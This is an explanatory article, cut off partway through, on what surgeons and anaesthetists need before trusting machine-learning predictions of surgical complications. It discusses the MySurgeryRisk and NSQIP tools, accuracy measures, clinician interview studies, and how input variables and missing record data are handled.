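# What surgeons and anaesthetists require before they trust AI predictions of surgical complications

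## Surgical risk tools and the problem of trusting them

A surgical risk tool is software that estimates the probability that a particular patient will have a complication or die after an operation. Complications include pneumonia, wound infection, blood clots, kidney injury and delirium. Surgeons perform over 310 million major operations a year worldwide. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) cites complication rates of up to 15% and death rates between 0.79% and 5.7% for these operations.

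Since 2013, American surgeons have had a public web calculator for surgical risk that they fill in by hand. Hospitals are now building tools with machine learning, in which a program works out from many past patients' records how patient characteristics relate to outcomes. Some of these tools take a new patient's details directly from the electronic health record. A risk tool can help a patient only if a clinician acts on its prediction, and it can hurt the patient if the prediction is wrong. Surgeons and anaesthetists therefore want to know several things about a tool before they rely on it. It is harder to establish whether knowing these things improves their judgement.

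### Who estimates risk, and what for

Surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive care doctors estimate a patient's surgical risk with or without software. For a planned operation, they do this mainly at the clinic visit, typically two to four weeks beforehand. Some of the doctors interviewed for *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) admitted to making an initial decision earlier, while reading the patient's chart. In an emergency, doctors estimate risk while making the diagnosis or while staff prepare the patient for the operating room. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* points out that a second estimate after surgery can also be worth making, because events during the operation may change how closely staff should watch the patient.

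The risk estimate most obviously affects whether to operate and by what route. Scar tissue from earlier operations, for instance, may lead a surgeon to choose open surgery over keyhole surgery. The estimate also affects what the team tries to improve before surgery. If poorly controlled diabetes or smoking accounts for much of the risk, the team may delay the operation to address it, or refer the patient to a cardiologist or a high-risk anaesthesia clinic.

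The risk estimate also affects where the patient recovers. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, warn that doctors who underestimate risk may send patients who need intensive care to general wards, which earlier research associates with more deaths in hospital. The estimate affects what the surgeon tells the family, too. "You can say there's a 30% chance you won't go home," one of the Florida doctors said. Some patients decline surgery once they learn how likely they are to spend weeks on a ventilator or be discharged to a rehabilitation facility.

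These decisions require different information about risk. Staff allocating a few intensive care beds may only need to know which patients are at greater risk than the others. For the conversation with the family, the percentage itself must be accurate, so that about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk of a complication go on to have it. Even an accurate percentage is of little use to a surgeon deciding what to treat before the operation without some idea of what contributes to the patient's risk.

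### Judgement, calculator, automatic tool

The oldest method is clinical judgement. A doctor combines test results, scans and medical history with what only a conversation reveals, such as how far the patient can walk. An anaesthetist in the Florida interviews reasoned that someone who can survive a walk around the block can probably survive the stress of most surgery. Health records seldom hold such information in a form that software can use, which gives judgement an advantage. But nobody can inspect a doctor's judgement. A neurosurgery resident who heard senior colleagues quote a risk below 1% wondered whether they had made the figure up.

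The manual alternative is a calculator from the American College of Surgeons, whose National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP) gathers standardised data on patients' condition before surgery and their complications afterwards. More than 500 American hospitals were contributing data when Bilimoria (2013) introduced the calculator. The user enters the planned procedure and about 20 facts about the patient, including age, body mass index, diabetes, smoking and whether the case is an emergency. The calculator then estimates the chance of each of 18 unfavourable outcomes within 30 days, according to the College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*. The College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator* gives the number of outcomes as 19 and describes the underlying data as over 5.0 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. The estimates stop at 30 days because the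 programme collects no later data. A surgeon who knows of some further danger can raise all the estimates by one or two standard deviations, but the calculator has no equivalent option to lower them.

Typing in a patient's details takes time, and the Florida doctors described using the calculator mainly for patients they already thought were at high risk. A calculator used only for such patients will rarely identify high risk in someone nobody was worried about. A survey of surgeons in one academic health system in 2019 and 2020, *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, found that only 20.8% used risk calculators most or all of the time. Hospitals cannot avoid the typing by building the calculator into their own systems, because the terms of use in the American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* forbid anyone to automate it or integrate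 it into a health record.

Automatic tools remove the need for manual data entry. The best documented is MySurgeryRisk, which a group at the University of Florida has developed through several versions. *MySurgeryRisk* (Bihorac, Ozrazgat-Baslanti and colleagues, 2019) presented the original version, which covered eight complications: acute kidney injury, sepsis, blood clots in the veins, wound complications, cardiovascular complications, neurological complications including delirium, more than 48 hours in intensive care, and more than 48 hours on a ventilator. It also estimated the chance of death at intervals up to two years. Later versions changed both the inputs and the outputs.

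| Version | Patients in the study | Input variables | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bihorac and colleagues, 2019 | 51,457 at one centre | 285 | Eight complications; death at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | 58,236 at one centre | 135 | The same eight complications; death within 30 and 90 days |
| Ren and colleagues, 2026 | 366,875 at 14 institutions | 99 | Intensive care admission, ventilation, acute kidney injury, death in hospital |

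An input variable is a piece of patient or procedure information that the model uses, such as age or serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function). The training cohort is the set of past patients whose records the developers used to build the model. For the 2019 version, these were adults who had major inpatient surgery in Gainesville, Florida, between 2000 and 2010.

The 2019 version displayed the eight complications as slices of a pie chart, coloured red for high risk and green for low. It also showed the three variables that contributed most to each score. Each complication had its own cutoff, close to how often that complication occurs, such as 0.35 for kidney injury and 0.03 for clots. A 5% risk of a clot would therefore show red and a 30% risk of kidney injury would show green, which a surgeon glancing at the colours might not realise.

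Like MySurgeryRisk, a model used at 20 University of Pittsburgh Medical Center hospitals is automatic. Clinicians use it to pick out high-risk patients and prepare them for surgery, MedTech Dive reported.

Both the NSQIP calculator and the automatic tools can be called black boxes, models whose users cannot follow how they get from inputs to output. The usual example is a neural network, which, as *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) explains, passes its inputs through so many layers of calculation that people can hardly ever fully understand how it reached a conclusion. The NSQIP calculator now uses machine learning too. *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its switch from logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted inputs, to extreme gradient boosting, which combines a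 long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. The 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk uses the same method. The two tools still differ in who enters the data, how many variables go in, and how much published evidence surgeons have seen. One surgeon in Florida said "Okay, fine, I'll use this black box" after reading the papers on NSQIP and finding that they fitted.

### Three measures of a good score

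Developers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) first. This is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the complication than for a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The 2026 MySurgeryRisk model has an AUROC of 0.95 for death in hospital, so in 95 of 100 such pairs it predicts a higher risk for the patient who died.

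The same measure allows a rough comparison between surgeons' judgement and the calculator. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, researchers texted surgeons just before 216 operations to ask whether the patient's risk was lower than average, average or higher. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) reports scores of 0.70 for a model using the surgeons' intuition, 0.83 for the NSQIP calculator and 0.83 for the two together. Intuition predicted complications, but adding it to the calculator did not improve the score. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the surgeons, since three answers cannot rank patients as finely as a percentage can. Most of the participants worked in trauma and emergency surgery.

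AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same, but every risk quoted to a family would be wrong. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed ones. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the complication. Mark Cohen, who helped develop the NSQIP calculator, called its calibration excellent after an analysis of 2.7 million records, in Infection Control Today's *ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Has Good Prediction Accuracy, Study Finds*.

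Good calibration across millions of patients does not guarantee good calibration for a particular group, though. In *Predictive validity of the ACS-NSQIP surgical risk calculator in geriatric patients*, an earlier version of the calculator predicted complications in 13.7% of 242 older patients having lower spine surgery, but 43.8% had them. It also predicted an average hospital stay of under six days, when the actual average was nearly 20. The difference in length of stay may mean that these patients' care differed a good deal from care in the hospitals that supplied the calculator's data, which a surgeon could not have seen from the score.

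The third measure is positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged as high risk who go on to have the complication. For death in hospital, the 2026 MySurgeryRisk model has a positive predictive value of 0.04, meaning that one in every 25 patients it flags dies. The value is low despite the model's AUROC of 0.95 because deaths are rare. Of every 1,000 patients in the group used to test the model, about eight died. The model flags seven of those eight, but it also flags 16% of the 992 survivors, or about 159 people. Of the 166 patients flagged, seven died, or roughly 4%.

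Whether that is good enough depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to a consultation about nutrition, 24 false alarms for each death may be acceptable, but that rate would be indefensible if the flag were grounds for cancelling an operation. Hassan and Zarif (2026), in *Beyond EuroSCORE II*, an editorial on heart surgery, make the general point that a gain in AUROC need not bring better decisions or outcomes for patients.

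### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Discussions of medical AI often use "trust" for three different things. Trust proper is a clinician's belief that a tool's output is a sound basis for a decision. Reliance is acting on that output. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, and it depends on matters such as whether the scores are well calibrated for patients like the one being treated. A surgeon may praise a tool in an interview but never use it, or doubt it but follow it because hospital policy requires a referral for every patient it flags.

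In the 2022 study of MySurgeryRisk, surgeons predicted complications in 100 cases, looked at the model's predictions, and then predicted again. Their accuracy did not change significantly. For blood clots, the model had an AUROC of 0.92, while the surgeons had 0.60 both before and after seeing its predictions, so they would have done better to rely on it. For acute kidney injury, the model scored 0.66 and the surgeons 0.78, and for cardiovascular complications the model scored 0.49, no better than chance. Only the difference for clots was statistically significant, so the other comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that surgeons could reasonably rely on the same platform for one complication and not for another.

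Too little trust harms a patient when a surgeon wrongly dismisses a high risk score and sends the patient to a general ward where nobody is watching closely enough. Too much trust can put a patient on the same ward. The 2026 model is less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, probably because important details get lost when their records move. Such a patient may get a low score because information is missing, and a doctor who trusts that score may not ask for an intensive care bed. An inflated score can also do harm if it leads a patient to decline an operation that would have helped.

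Davidson and colleagues observe that AI research has paid less attention to overtrust than to distrust, even though people have trusted autopilots and robots too much. If they are right, it is a mistake to treat more trust as the goal, because patients need doctors to trust a tool in proportion to its trustworthiness.

There is some disagreement about how to achieve this. Brandenburg and colleagues hold that surgeons can rely on an imperfectly accurate model if they understand why it produced a given output and how uncertain that output is. The surgeon who accepted NSQIP as a black box relied instead on published evidence that the calculator works. Both approaches are reasonable, but a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong score, and good published results may come from patients quite unlike the one now deciding about surgery.

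### What clinicians ask for

The 20 surgeons and anaesthetists interviewed in Florida asked which input variables the model uses, how much each one counts, and what happens when an entry is out of date, missing or contradicted elsewhere in the chart. They also asked where the data came from, and some objected that the training cohort came from a single institution and included only people who had gone through with surgery. They wanted a definition of each complication, since "mechanical ventilation" could mean an hour on a ventilator or more than two days.

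The clinicians also wanted the reasons for each patient's score. One said that knowing only that a patient's risk is high does not help a surgeon, because the point is to find something to change before the operation. The tool also had to fit with clinical work. Nearly everyone wanted it inside Epic, the hospital's electronic record system, and the score had to be ready in time. One anaesthetist imagined receiving it after the first appointment and having to ring the patient to say that they were no longer a good candidate for surgery.

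## How researchers find out what clinicians require

The Florida doctors made their demands in co-design sessions, which are interviews or focus groups where future users respond to a prototype and help to shape it. How much weight a demand deserves depends on who took part and what the researchers showed them. Three other studies of surgical risk tools used different methods, which partly explains why their answers differ.

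### Eleven sessions in Florida

Davidson and colleagues chose participants to cover a range of experience rather than drawing them at random. The 20 surgeons and anaesthetists ranged from residents, who are still training in their specialty, to senior attending physicians. All worked at the institution whose records the developers had used to train MySurgeryRisk. The interview guide allowed for individual interviews or groups of three to five. Since 20 people took part in 11 sessions, some interviews must have been individual.

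Each session began with the interviewer reading out a vignette, a short description of an imaginary patient. Mr. Jones, aged 67, was about to have part of his pancreas removed by keyhole surgery because of a growth in its main duct. He had high blood pressure, high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of 32, and he had smoked half a pack a day for 30 years. The doctors said what else they would expect to know about him at this stage, what they would like to know but might not, and what they would do next. The interviewer then asked each doctor to explain the choice, and focused on the points where the doctors differed.

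The researchers then showed the doctors the prototype, a web interface displaying invented patient data. This order was sensible because the doctors described their current practice before seeing what the developers thought they needed. The vignette may still have steered them. Mr. Jones smokes, is obese and has diabetes, all of which a surgeon can try to address before operating. One doctor, who wanted to see how a patient's risk would change, asked "If he quits smoking… what will happen?", and "he" may well have been Mr. Jones. A vignette about a fit young man with a ruptured spleen would have given the doctors much less reason to ask about risks they could modify.

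Two coders then analysed the transcripts. In thematic analysis, researchers label each relevant passage with a short code, group similar codes, and gather the groups into broader themes. Davidson and colleagues arrived at 14 categories of code under five themes: how doctors think through a decision, how they assess risk now, how they imagine assessing it with MySurgeryRisk, what they thought of the prototype, and what would make the tool trustworthy. Most of these themes follow the order of the session, so although they organise the discussion well, they are not five subjects that the doctors raised unprompted.

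Researchers doing this kind of work often stop recruiting at saturation, the point at which further sessions produce nothing new. Davidson and colleagues report reaching it after 20 participants. They do not report how often the two coders agreed or what rule they used to judge saturation, such as a number of consecutive sessions without a new code. Even a strict rule would have established saturation only for people like those interviewed, who were Florida doctors. A nurse or a surgeon from a small community hospital might still have added a great deal. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025, and Ren and colleagues, from the same Florida group, still cited it as a preprint in April 2026.

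### From a remark to a requirement

One surgeon looking at the prototype imagined a patient whose cholesterol results were over a year old. "Will it not be able to calculate it?" the surgeon asked, or would it use the old results anyway? The coders filed this under "prototype question", within the theme of feedback on the prototype. In their discussion, Davidson and colleagues combined it with other remarks about unreliable records and concluded that developers must let clinicians see how the model handles inconsistent data. The researchers had turned a question about what the tool does into a statement of what it should do. Most of the interpretation in a study like this happens at that step.

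Another surgeon warned that the patient histories in Epic are often inaccurate. The coders put that remark under "prototype challenges", within the theme of trustworthiness. Both surgeons were worried about bad data in the record, but the coders assigned their remarks to different themes. The number of remarks in each theme therefore depends partly on how the coders sorted them, which makes it an imperfect measure of what worries doctors most.

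A later paper can also give a remark more weight than it had originally. Davidson and colleagues attribute to one focus group the objection that MySurgeryRisk had been trained on patients from a single institution. A year later, Ren and colleagues described this as a primary concern that had hindered adoption, and wrote that the feedback had "prompted the current iteration", which was built on data from 14 institutions. The objection was a good one regardless of how many doctors raised it, but the focus group sessions provide no evidence that it is a primary concern among surgeons in general.

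### Three other ways of asking

Abraham, Bartek and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk management*, used cognitive walkthroughs at Washington University in St. Louis to test displays of predicted risk for five complications: acute kidney injury, delirium, pneumonia, and blood clots in the deep veins and in the lungs. In a cognitive walkthrough, a participant works through a realistic task on an interface step by step while a researcher looks for places where the participant misreads something or gets stuck. The displays were meant for care after surgery, such as when the operating team hands a patient over to intensive care. The tool explained its predictions with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input variables as positive and negative contributions, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*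 (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025).

*User-Centered Design of a Machine Learning Dashboard for Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (Fritz, Pugazenthi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the same university worked with anaesthesia staff in three phases. The team first ran focus groups and a card-sorting exercise, in which participants arrange cards to show how they organise information. It then drew a static mock-up, had participants use it to assess a simulated patient, and interviewed them afterwards. In the last phase, the team put a realistic prototype inside the electronic health record, and participants said aloud what they were thinking as they assessed a simulated patient.

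For *Decision Support in Cardiac Surgery* (2024), Lapp, Bouamrane and colleagues interviewed heart surgeons and anaesthetists in Scotland between December 2018 and July 2019. They had no tool to show the clinicians and wanted to find out what a future one should do.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What the researchers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 20 surgeons and anaesthetists | A web prototype with invented data, after hearing a vignette | How they decide now, and what they would change in the tool |
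| Abraham and colleagues | 17 surgeons, anaesthetists, intensive care doctors, nurses and nurse anaesthetists | Displays of risk for five complications | Whether their own risk rankings matched the model's, and how to improve the display |
| Fritz and colleagues | 25 anaesthetists, residents and nurse anaesthetists | Cards, then a static mock-up, then a prototype in the health record | What they need, and whether they can use the display to assess a patient |
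| Lapp and colleagues | 11 cardiac surgeons and anaesthetists | No tool | What goes wrong in heart surgery, how they prevent it, and what a new model should predict |

Some of the Scottish clinicians suggested that hospitals should improve their records of how often complications happen before anyone tries to predict them. A prototype might have discouraged this suggestion, because it is awkward to tell people who have already built a model that they should have done something else first. The Florida developers had published their model in 2019, and in 2023 *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications* still listed physicians' attitudes to explainability as something to explore. By the time of the co-design sessions, the doctors could easily influence the interface, but changing the model meant building a new version.

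Clinicians asked this early tend to give general answers. The Scottish interviewees wanted personalised predictions and thorough validation, which is reasonable but leaves a developer with most of the decisions still to make. They could not say whether a particular screen was readable because they had none to look at.

Fritz and colleagues' three-phase study suggests that a display needs testing in use even after clinicians have described in detail what they want. In the focus groups, participants asked for a simple layout with colour and graphs that would be quick to read. The designers had those answers and the reactions to a mock-up when they built the final prototype, but participants still had problems with how it presented information and how it functioned when they tried to assess a patient with it. They nevertheless gave it an average of 82.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale,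 a standard ten-question survey about how easy a product is to use.

In addition to interviewing clinicians, Abraham and colleagues had them rank each complication risk independently. The rankings largely agreed with the model's estimates, which suggests the model is plausible, although the clinicians and the model could be wrong in the same way. The agreement also limits what we can learn about trust from the study. Clinicians who mostly agreed with the model had little occasion to say what they would need before accepting a score that contradicted their own judgment, which is the kind of score that could change a patient's care.

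### What 20 people can show

Small samples are common in this field. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies and found that the purely qualitative ones had between 2 and 21 participants. The 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians each.

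Small samples like these will pick up most of the common concerns and a fair number of the less common ones. If 10% of surgeons have a particular concern, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen surgeons shares it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With 11 surgeons, it is about 69%. If 30% of surgeons have the concern, the chances rise to 99.9% and 98%. But a small study can't reliably distinguish a concern that 30% of surgeons share from one that 50% share, because both will almost certainly come up. The real chances are lower than these figures, since the researchers didn't choose participants at random and a doctor may have a concern without mentioning it.

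Some researchers report counts anyway. In *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, a study of software that detects artery disease in the legs, 7 of 12 clinicians wanted the tool inside the electronic health record. Even if those 12 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 28% to 85%. A developer can conclude that some clinicians want integration, but can infer very little about how many. Near-unanimous results are more informative. In Florida, nearly all participants wanted MySurgeryRisk inside Epic, which would be unlikely if most doctors at that hospital were indifferent.

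Focus groups make it even harder to count how many clinicians hold a view, because participants hear each other. The surgeon who complained about inaccurate histories in Epic ended by telling a colleague, "I think that's basically the same thing you were saying." The two may have had the same worry independently, or one may have persuaded the other.

Lapp and colleagues invited 64 surgeons and anaesthetists at three Scottish hospitals three times, and 11 accepted. Nine of the 11 came from the Golden Jubilee National Hospital, where one of the researchers works, and none of the 19 people invited in Edinburgh took part. Clinicians who volunteer for an interview about prediction tools are probably more interested in them than those who ignore three invitations. Lapp and colleagues still argue that their findings apply to modern cardiac centres worldwide, because practice guidelines are similar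 across countries. This seems too strong, since hospitals with similar guidelines can still have different record systems, and their doctors can have different reasons for not using existing calculators. Davidson and colleagues more cautiously warn that their participants, who were mostly white and worked at an academic hospital active in AI research, may not represent doctors in community hospitals.

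### Colleagues, invented patients and good intentions

Parisa Rashidi and Azra Bihorac, who co-wrote the Florida study, also helped to develop MySurgeryRisk. The paper does not name the interviewers, but the prototype was "our current tool design" in their script, so the doctors knew that they were commenting on the work of people at their own institution. Several called it impressive or exciting, but such compliments are hard to interpret because most people are polite about a colleague's project. Criticism is more believable because politeness discourages it. The doctors told the team that the display was dense and could overwhelm someone short of time.

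Favourable responses are common. Gambetti and colleagues classified clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 of their 31 evaluations, neutral in the other 11, and negative in none. Researchers may not publish their failures, or clinicians may judge prototypes generously. Either way, a favourable response is weak evidence that a tool is good.

One advantage of interviewing colleagues is that doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data know how its records are created and where they go wrong. Davidson and colleagues count this among the study's strengths. An outsider might not have thought to mention that patients give different answers about their medication from one conversation to the next.

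Because the data were invented, participants also couldn't check the model's scores against patients they remembered, which might have shown them something the model had missed. They could judge whether the screen was clear and showed the right sort of information, but they never saw the model make a mistake, so they had to imagine what they would want from it when it did. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 studies from their review because people had simulated the AI. They reasoned that real models have limitations that the design of an explanation must take into account. The Florida prototype was designed for a real model, but its invented patients hid the model's limitations in much the same way.

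Finally, the doctors described what they would do, but nobody observed them doing it. Many pictured themselves opening MySurgeryRisk in clinic, while one more doubtful resident said, "I'm not sure that this would change my practice". Neither prediction is strong evidence of whether doctors would rely on the tool. A randomised trial at the university where Fritz and colleagues worked gives some reason for caution. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (2026) reports that access to machine-learning predictions did not improve clinicians' performance, because they stayed anchored to their own estimates.

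### Why begin with such weak evidence

Before a tool exists, researchers can show doctors a mock-up with invented patients. Observing doctors use the real tool would give better evidence, but developers would first have to build it and connect it to a hospital's records, and by then changes are expensive. They can alter a mock-up in a few hours. Because the patients are invented, there is no privacy to protect and a faulty score cannot affect anyone's treatment.

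Lapp and colleagues cite the IDEAL framework, a scheme for introducing new surgical procedures and devices in stages, to justify their early interviews with 11 clinicians. Its Stage 0 comes before any clinical use and includes finding out how clinicians see the problem. The researchers consider the lack of user involvement during development the main reason hospitals so rarely adopt decision-support tools successfully. If they are right, the interviews were much better than none, despite their flaws.

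Gambetti and colleagues prefer tests in which real experts do real tasks. For an early prototype, they accept even simulated tests with no human participants, as long as careful testing on real tasks follows. The Florida group plans tests of this kind. Davidson and colleagues plan to have doctors think aloud while using a revised interface. Ren and colleagues propose a pilot to measure how often clinicians consult the risk reports, followed by a randomised trial across the network's hospitals.

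Developers should also look for more evidence when a requirement would take more work to meet. If one surgeon worries about old cholesterol results, they can print the date next to each result, and little is lost if no other surgeon cares. Rebuilding a model with data from 14 institutions takes much more work, and one focus group's objection would be a weak reason to do it on its own. In that case, the developers also had a statistical reason, because a model trained on one hospital's patients may perform worse on another's.

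## Which variables go in, and what happens when they are wrong or missing

One Florida surgeon told Davidson and colleagues that understanding MySurgeryRisk's input variables would "make it a little easier to trust right away". Developers can easily publish a list of variables. Doctors also asked how much each variable counts and what happens to old, missing or conflicting entries. These questions are harder to answer because the answers depend on programming choices that are not visible in the score.

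### From 137 variables to 99

For the 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk, Ren and colleagues kept 99 of the 137 variables they counted in the previous version. They dropped some, such as the type of anaesthesia, because the 14 institutions' shared database did not contain them, and some laboratory measures because they duplicated others. They also dropped surgeon identity and zip code because these would make the model harder to use elsewhere, and smoking status because, they said, hospitals do not routinely collect it.

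A surgeon would probably notice that the list omits smoking. The Florida doctor who asked what would happen if a patient quit smoking could not use this model to find out. Two patients who differ only in whether they smoke get the same score, though smoking can affect the score indirectly through other information in the record, such as a diagnosis of lung disease. Leaving smoking out is defensible, because a variable that many hospitals record badly may add little. But the new model's high AUROC does not show that smoking was unimportant, because the developers also changed which patients were included and how some complications were defined.

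Keeping smoking status might not have given the surgeon a useful answer anyway. At the Israeli hospital in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, smokers had lower odds of a surgical infection than other patients, so the model predicted a lower risk for them. Its developers could not explain this. Obesity also lowered the predicted risk, which they attributed to 85% of their overweight patients having weight-loss surgery, an operation that seldom leads to infection. A surgeon who used this model to see what would happen if Mr. Jones quit smoking might have seen his predicted risk go up.

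A basic points score gives every variable a fixed weight, but in a model made of many decision trees, such as MySurgeryRisk, the effect of age can depend on the operation. Developers of these models therefore usually report each variable's average influence across patients. In the 2026 model, the surgical procedure was the most influential variable for all four outcomes, followed by the clinician's specialty. Neither helps a surgeon much in finding something to treat before the operation.

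Even "procedure" can mean different things on different input lists. Staff at the Israeli hospital often had not entered the planned operation before surgery, so the developers used the patient's past operations instead. Kowadlo, Mittelberg and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of 'Patient Optimizer' (POP) algorithms for predicting surgical risk*, had no label for the booked operation in their Australian data and estimated it from the first procedure that was not preparatory. A useful input list therefore has to give each variable's source as well as its name.

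### The surgeon as an input variable

Ren and colleagues also tested putting surgeon identity back into the 2026 model. It became the most influential variable for acute kidney injury and replaced specialty in second place for almost all the other outcomes. They take this as evidence that surgeons' technical skill, experience and care of patients around the operation significantly affect recovery.

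That may be true, but adding surgeon identity barely changed the model's accuracy, which should have improved if the variable had supplied much new information about who would develop kidney injury. Surgeon identity may mostly have replaced information the model was already getting from the procedure and the specialty. A surgeon who repairs aortas will see more kidney injury than one who repairs hernias, however skilled they both are. Surgeons can also learn little from a ranking about which variables matter, since adding one variable can change the order while leaving the predictions much the same.

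How the developers encode the surgeon affects what that variable measures. The 2026 model represents each procedure by the odds of a complication among past patients who had it. If the developers treated surgeons the same way, the variable would in effect be each surgeon's complication record. A surgeon with 30 kidney injuries in 200 operations would have a rate of 15%, and a colleague with 10 in 200 would have 5%. Those rates do not separate skill from the difficulty of the cases. A new surgeon with one kidney injury in five operations would have a rate of 20%, which would be mostly chance.

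Ren and colleagues argue that including the surgeon as a variable would make informed consent more transparent and help hospitals match high-risk patients with suitable surgical teams. Patients have a strong interest in knowing whether their risk depends on who operates. But if the variable partly reflects how difficult a surgeon's cases are, disclosing it could steer patients away from the surgeon best able to treat them. Surgeons might also start refusing difficult patients if each complication raised the predicted risk for everyone they operated on afterwards.

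Using the variable without disclosing it would be worse, because a surgeon might see a high predicted risk of kidney injury and look for a cause in the patient when part of the risk came from the surgeon's own record. The mobile app that Ren and colleagues described in 2022 already showed surgeons how their pattern of complications compared with their peers'. Surgeons can use such a comparison to improve, and it does not change what a patient hears about an operation.

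The developers left out surgeon identity because an identifier from one hospital means nothing at another. A hospital training a model only for its own use would not have that reason, and would have to decide whether to include surgeon identity and what to tell its surgeons and their patients.

### What a label leaves out

The Florida doctors said that "obesity" in a record is inadequate without a body mass index. For diabetes they wanted the A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and for heart disease they wanted blood pressure readings. A model that receives diabetes only as a "yes" cannot distinguish a patient who controls the disease well from one whose blood sugar has been far too high for years.

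Developers often lack the data for more detailed measures. Kowadlo and colleagues could calculate a body mass index for only 43% of their 11,475 admissions, mainly because staff had not recorded the patient's height. In their model, diabetes also lowered the predicted risk of kidney failure after surgery. They suggest that doctors may manage patients with diabetes more actively, or that other factors distorted the result because there were few cases of kidney failure. A surgeon who saw "diabetes" on the input list would assume that it raised the predicted risk.

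Medical records seldom contain reliable information on some of the factors the Florida doctors considered most influential, including frailty, cognitive impairment, recent weight loss and functional capacity (how much physical effort a patient can manage). Some doctors wanted staff to assess these in a standard way but acknowledged that there was often too little time or money.

Prediction models can include a patient's functional capacity. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes models at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis that use functional capacity as staff record it in the assessment before surgery. Such models depend on staff completing that assessment before the tool calculates the score.

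The doctors also mentioned patients' goals, which matter more to the decision than to the prediction. A strong wish to avoid a nursing home may be a good reason not to operate, but it does not make pneumonia more likely. Goals can still affect some outcomes, such as spending more than 48 hours on a ventilator, because a patient who has refused a ventilator will not be put on one however ill they become.

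### Old, conflicting and wrong entries

The surgeon who asked about year-old cholesterol results could have had at least a partial answer. The 2022 version of MySurgeryRisk used record data from the year before surgery, so it could have counted a result from 11 months before surgery in full but would have ignored one from 13 months before. The surgeon would need to see the result's date and the one-year rule to know whether the result was used.

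Other models use the most recent laboratory values, including the St. Louis models and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients*. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, tested a version of this approach on the records of 886 children in intensive care. They deleted values from a complete dataset and compared several ways of filling the gaps. Carrying the last measurement forward came closest to the true values. But this method assumes that a value has stayed stable since it was last measured, which is much less likely for a blood test from last year than for measurements in that unit, where nurses assess patients at least every four hours.

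Developers also need a rule for choosing between results that disagree. The patient's highest creatinine before surgery is one of the more important variables for kidney injury in the 2026 MySurgeryRisk model. Suppose a patient's creatinine rose to 2.4 mg/dL during an infection in March and was back to 0.9 by June. A tool that takes the latest result will use 0.9, while one that takes the highest will use 2.4 if it searches back as far as March. Either rule is defensible, since the March episode may be a sign of vulnerable kidneys, but a surgeon who had looked only at the June result would find a score based on 2.4 puzzling.

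Wrong entries are harder to deal with than missing ones. Software can detect a blank field, but a mistaken diagnosis of heart failure looks just like a correct one. The Florida doctors raised unreliable and incomplete records more often than any other problem with their current work, describing outdated lists of medications and diagnoses and missing information from other hospitals. Doctors deal with this by asking the patient again. Typing about 20 facts into the NSQIP calculator is tedious, but the person entering them sees every one and has a chance to notice a mistake.

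Automatic data cleaning can also cause problems. For the 2026 model, Ren and colleagues removed the top and bottom 1% of values as outliers. This gets rid of many typing errors, but some extreme results are real. If the software then fills the gap with a typical value, the model will receive a normal result for a patient whose blood test was dangerously abnormal. This could be one reason the model is less reliable for patients with severe metabolic disturbances, although Ren and colleagues do not suggest it.

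### One missing albumin result

Albumin is a blood protein that surgeons check partly because low levels can be a sign of malnutrition. Developers can leave it out of a model when many patients have no result. *Predicting Postoperative Delirium in Older Patients Before Elective Surgery* did so after finding that 60% of 1,624 values were missing. Developers who keep albumin must decide what the model does when the value is missing.

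A missing laboratory result can itself be a clue to a patient's health. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that about a quarter had no laboratory results from the previous year. They compared patients by ASA class, an anaesthetist's grade of overall health. After adjustment for age, procedure and other factors, patients with life-threatening disease had results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A missing result often means that the patient seemed well, but it can also mean that there was no time to test or that the result is in another hospital's system.

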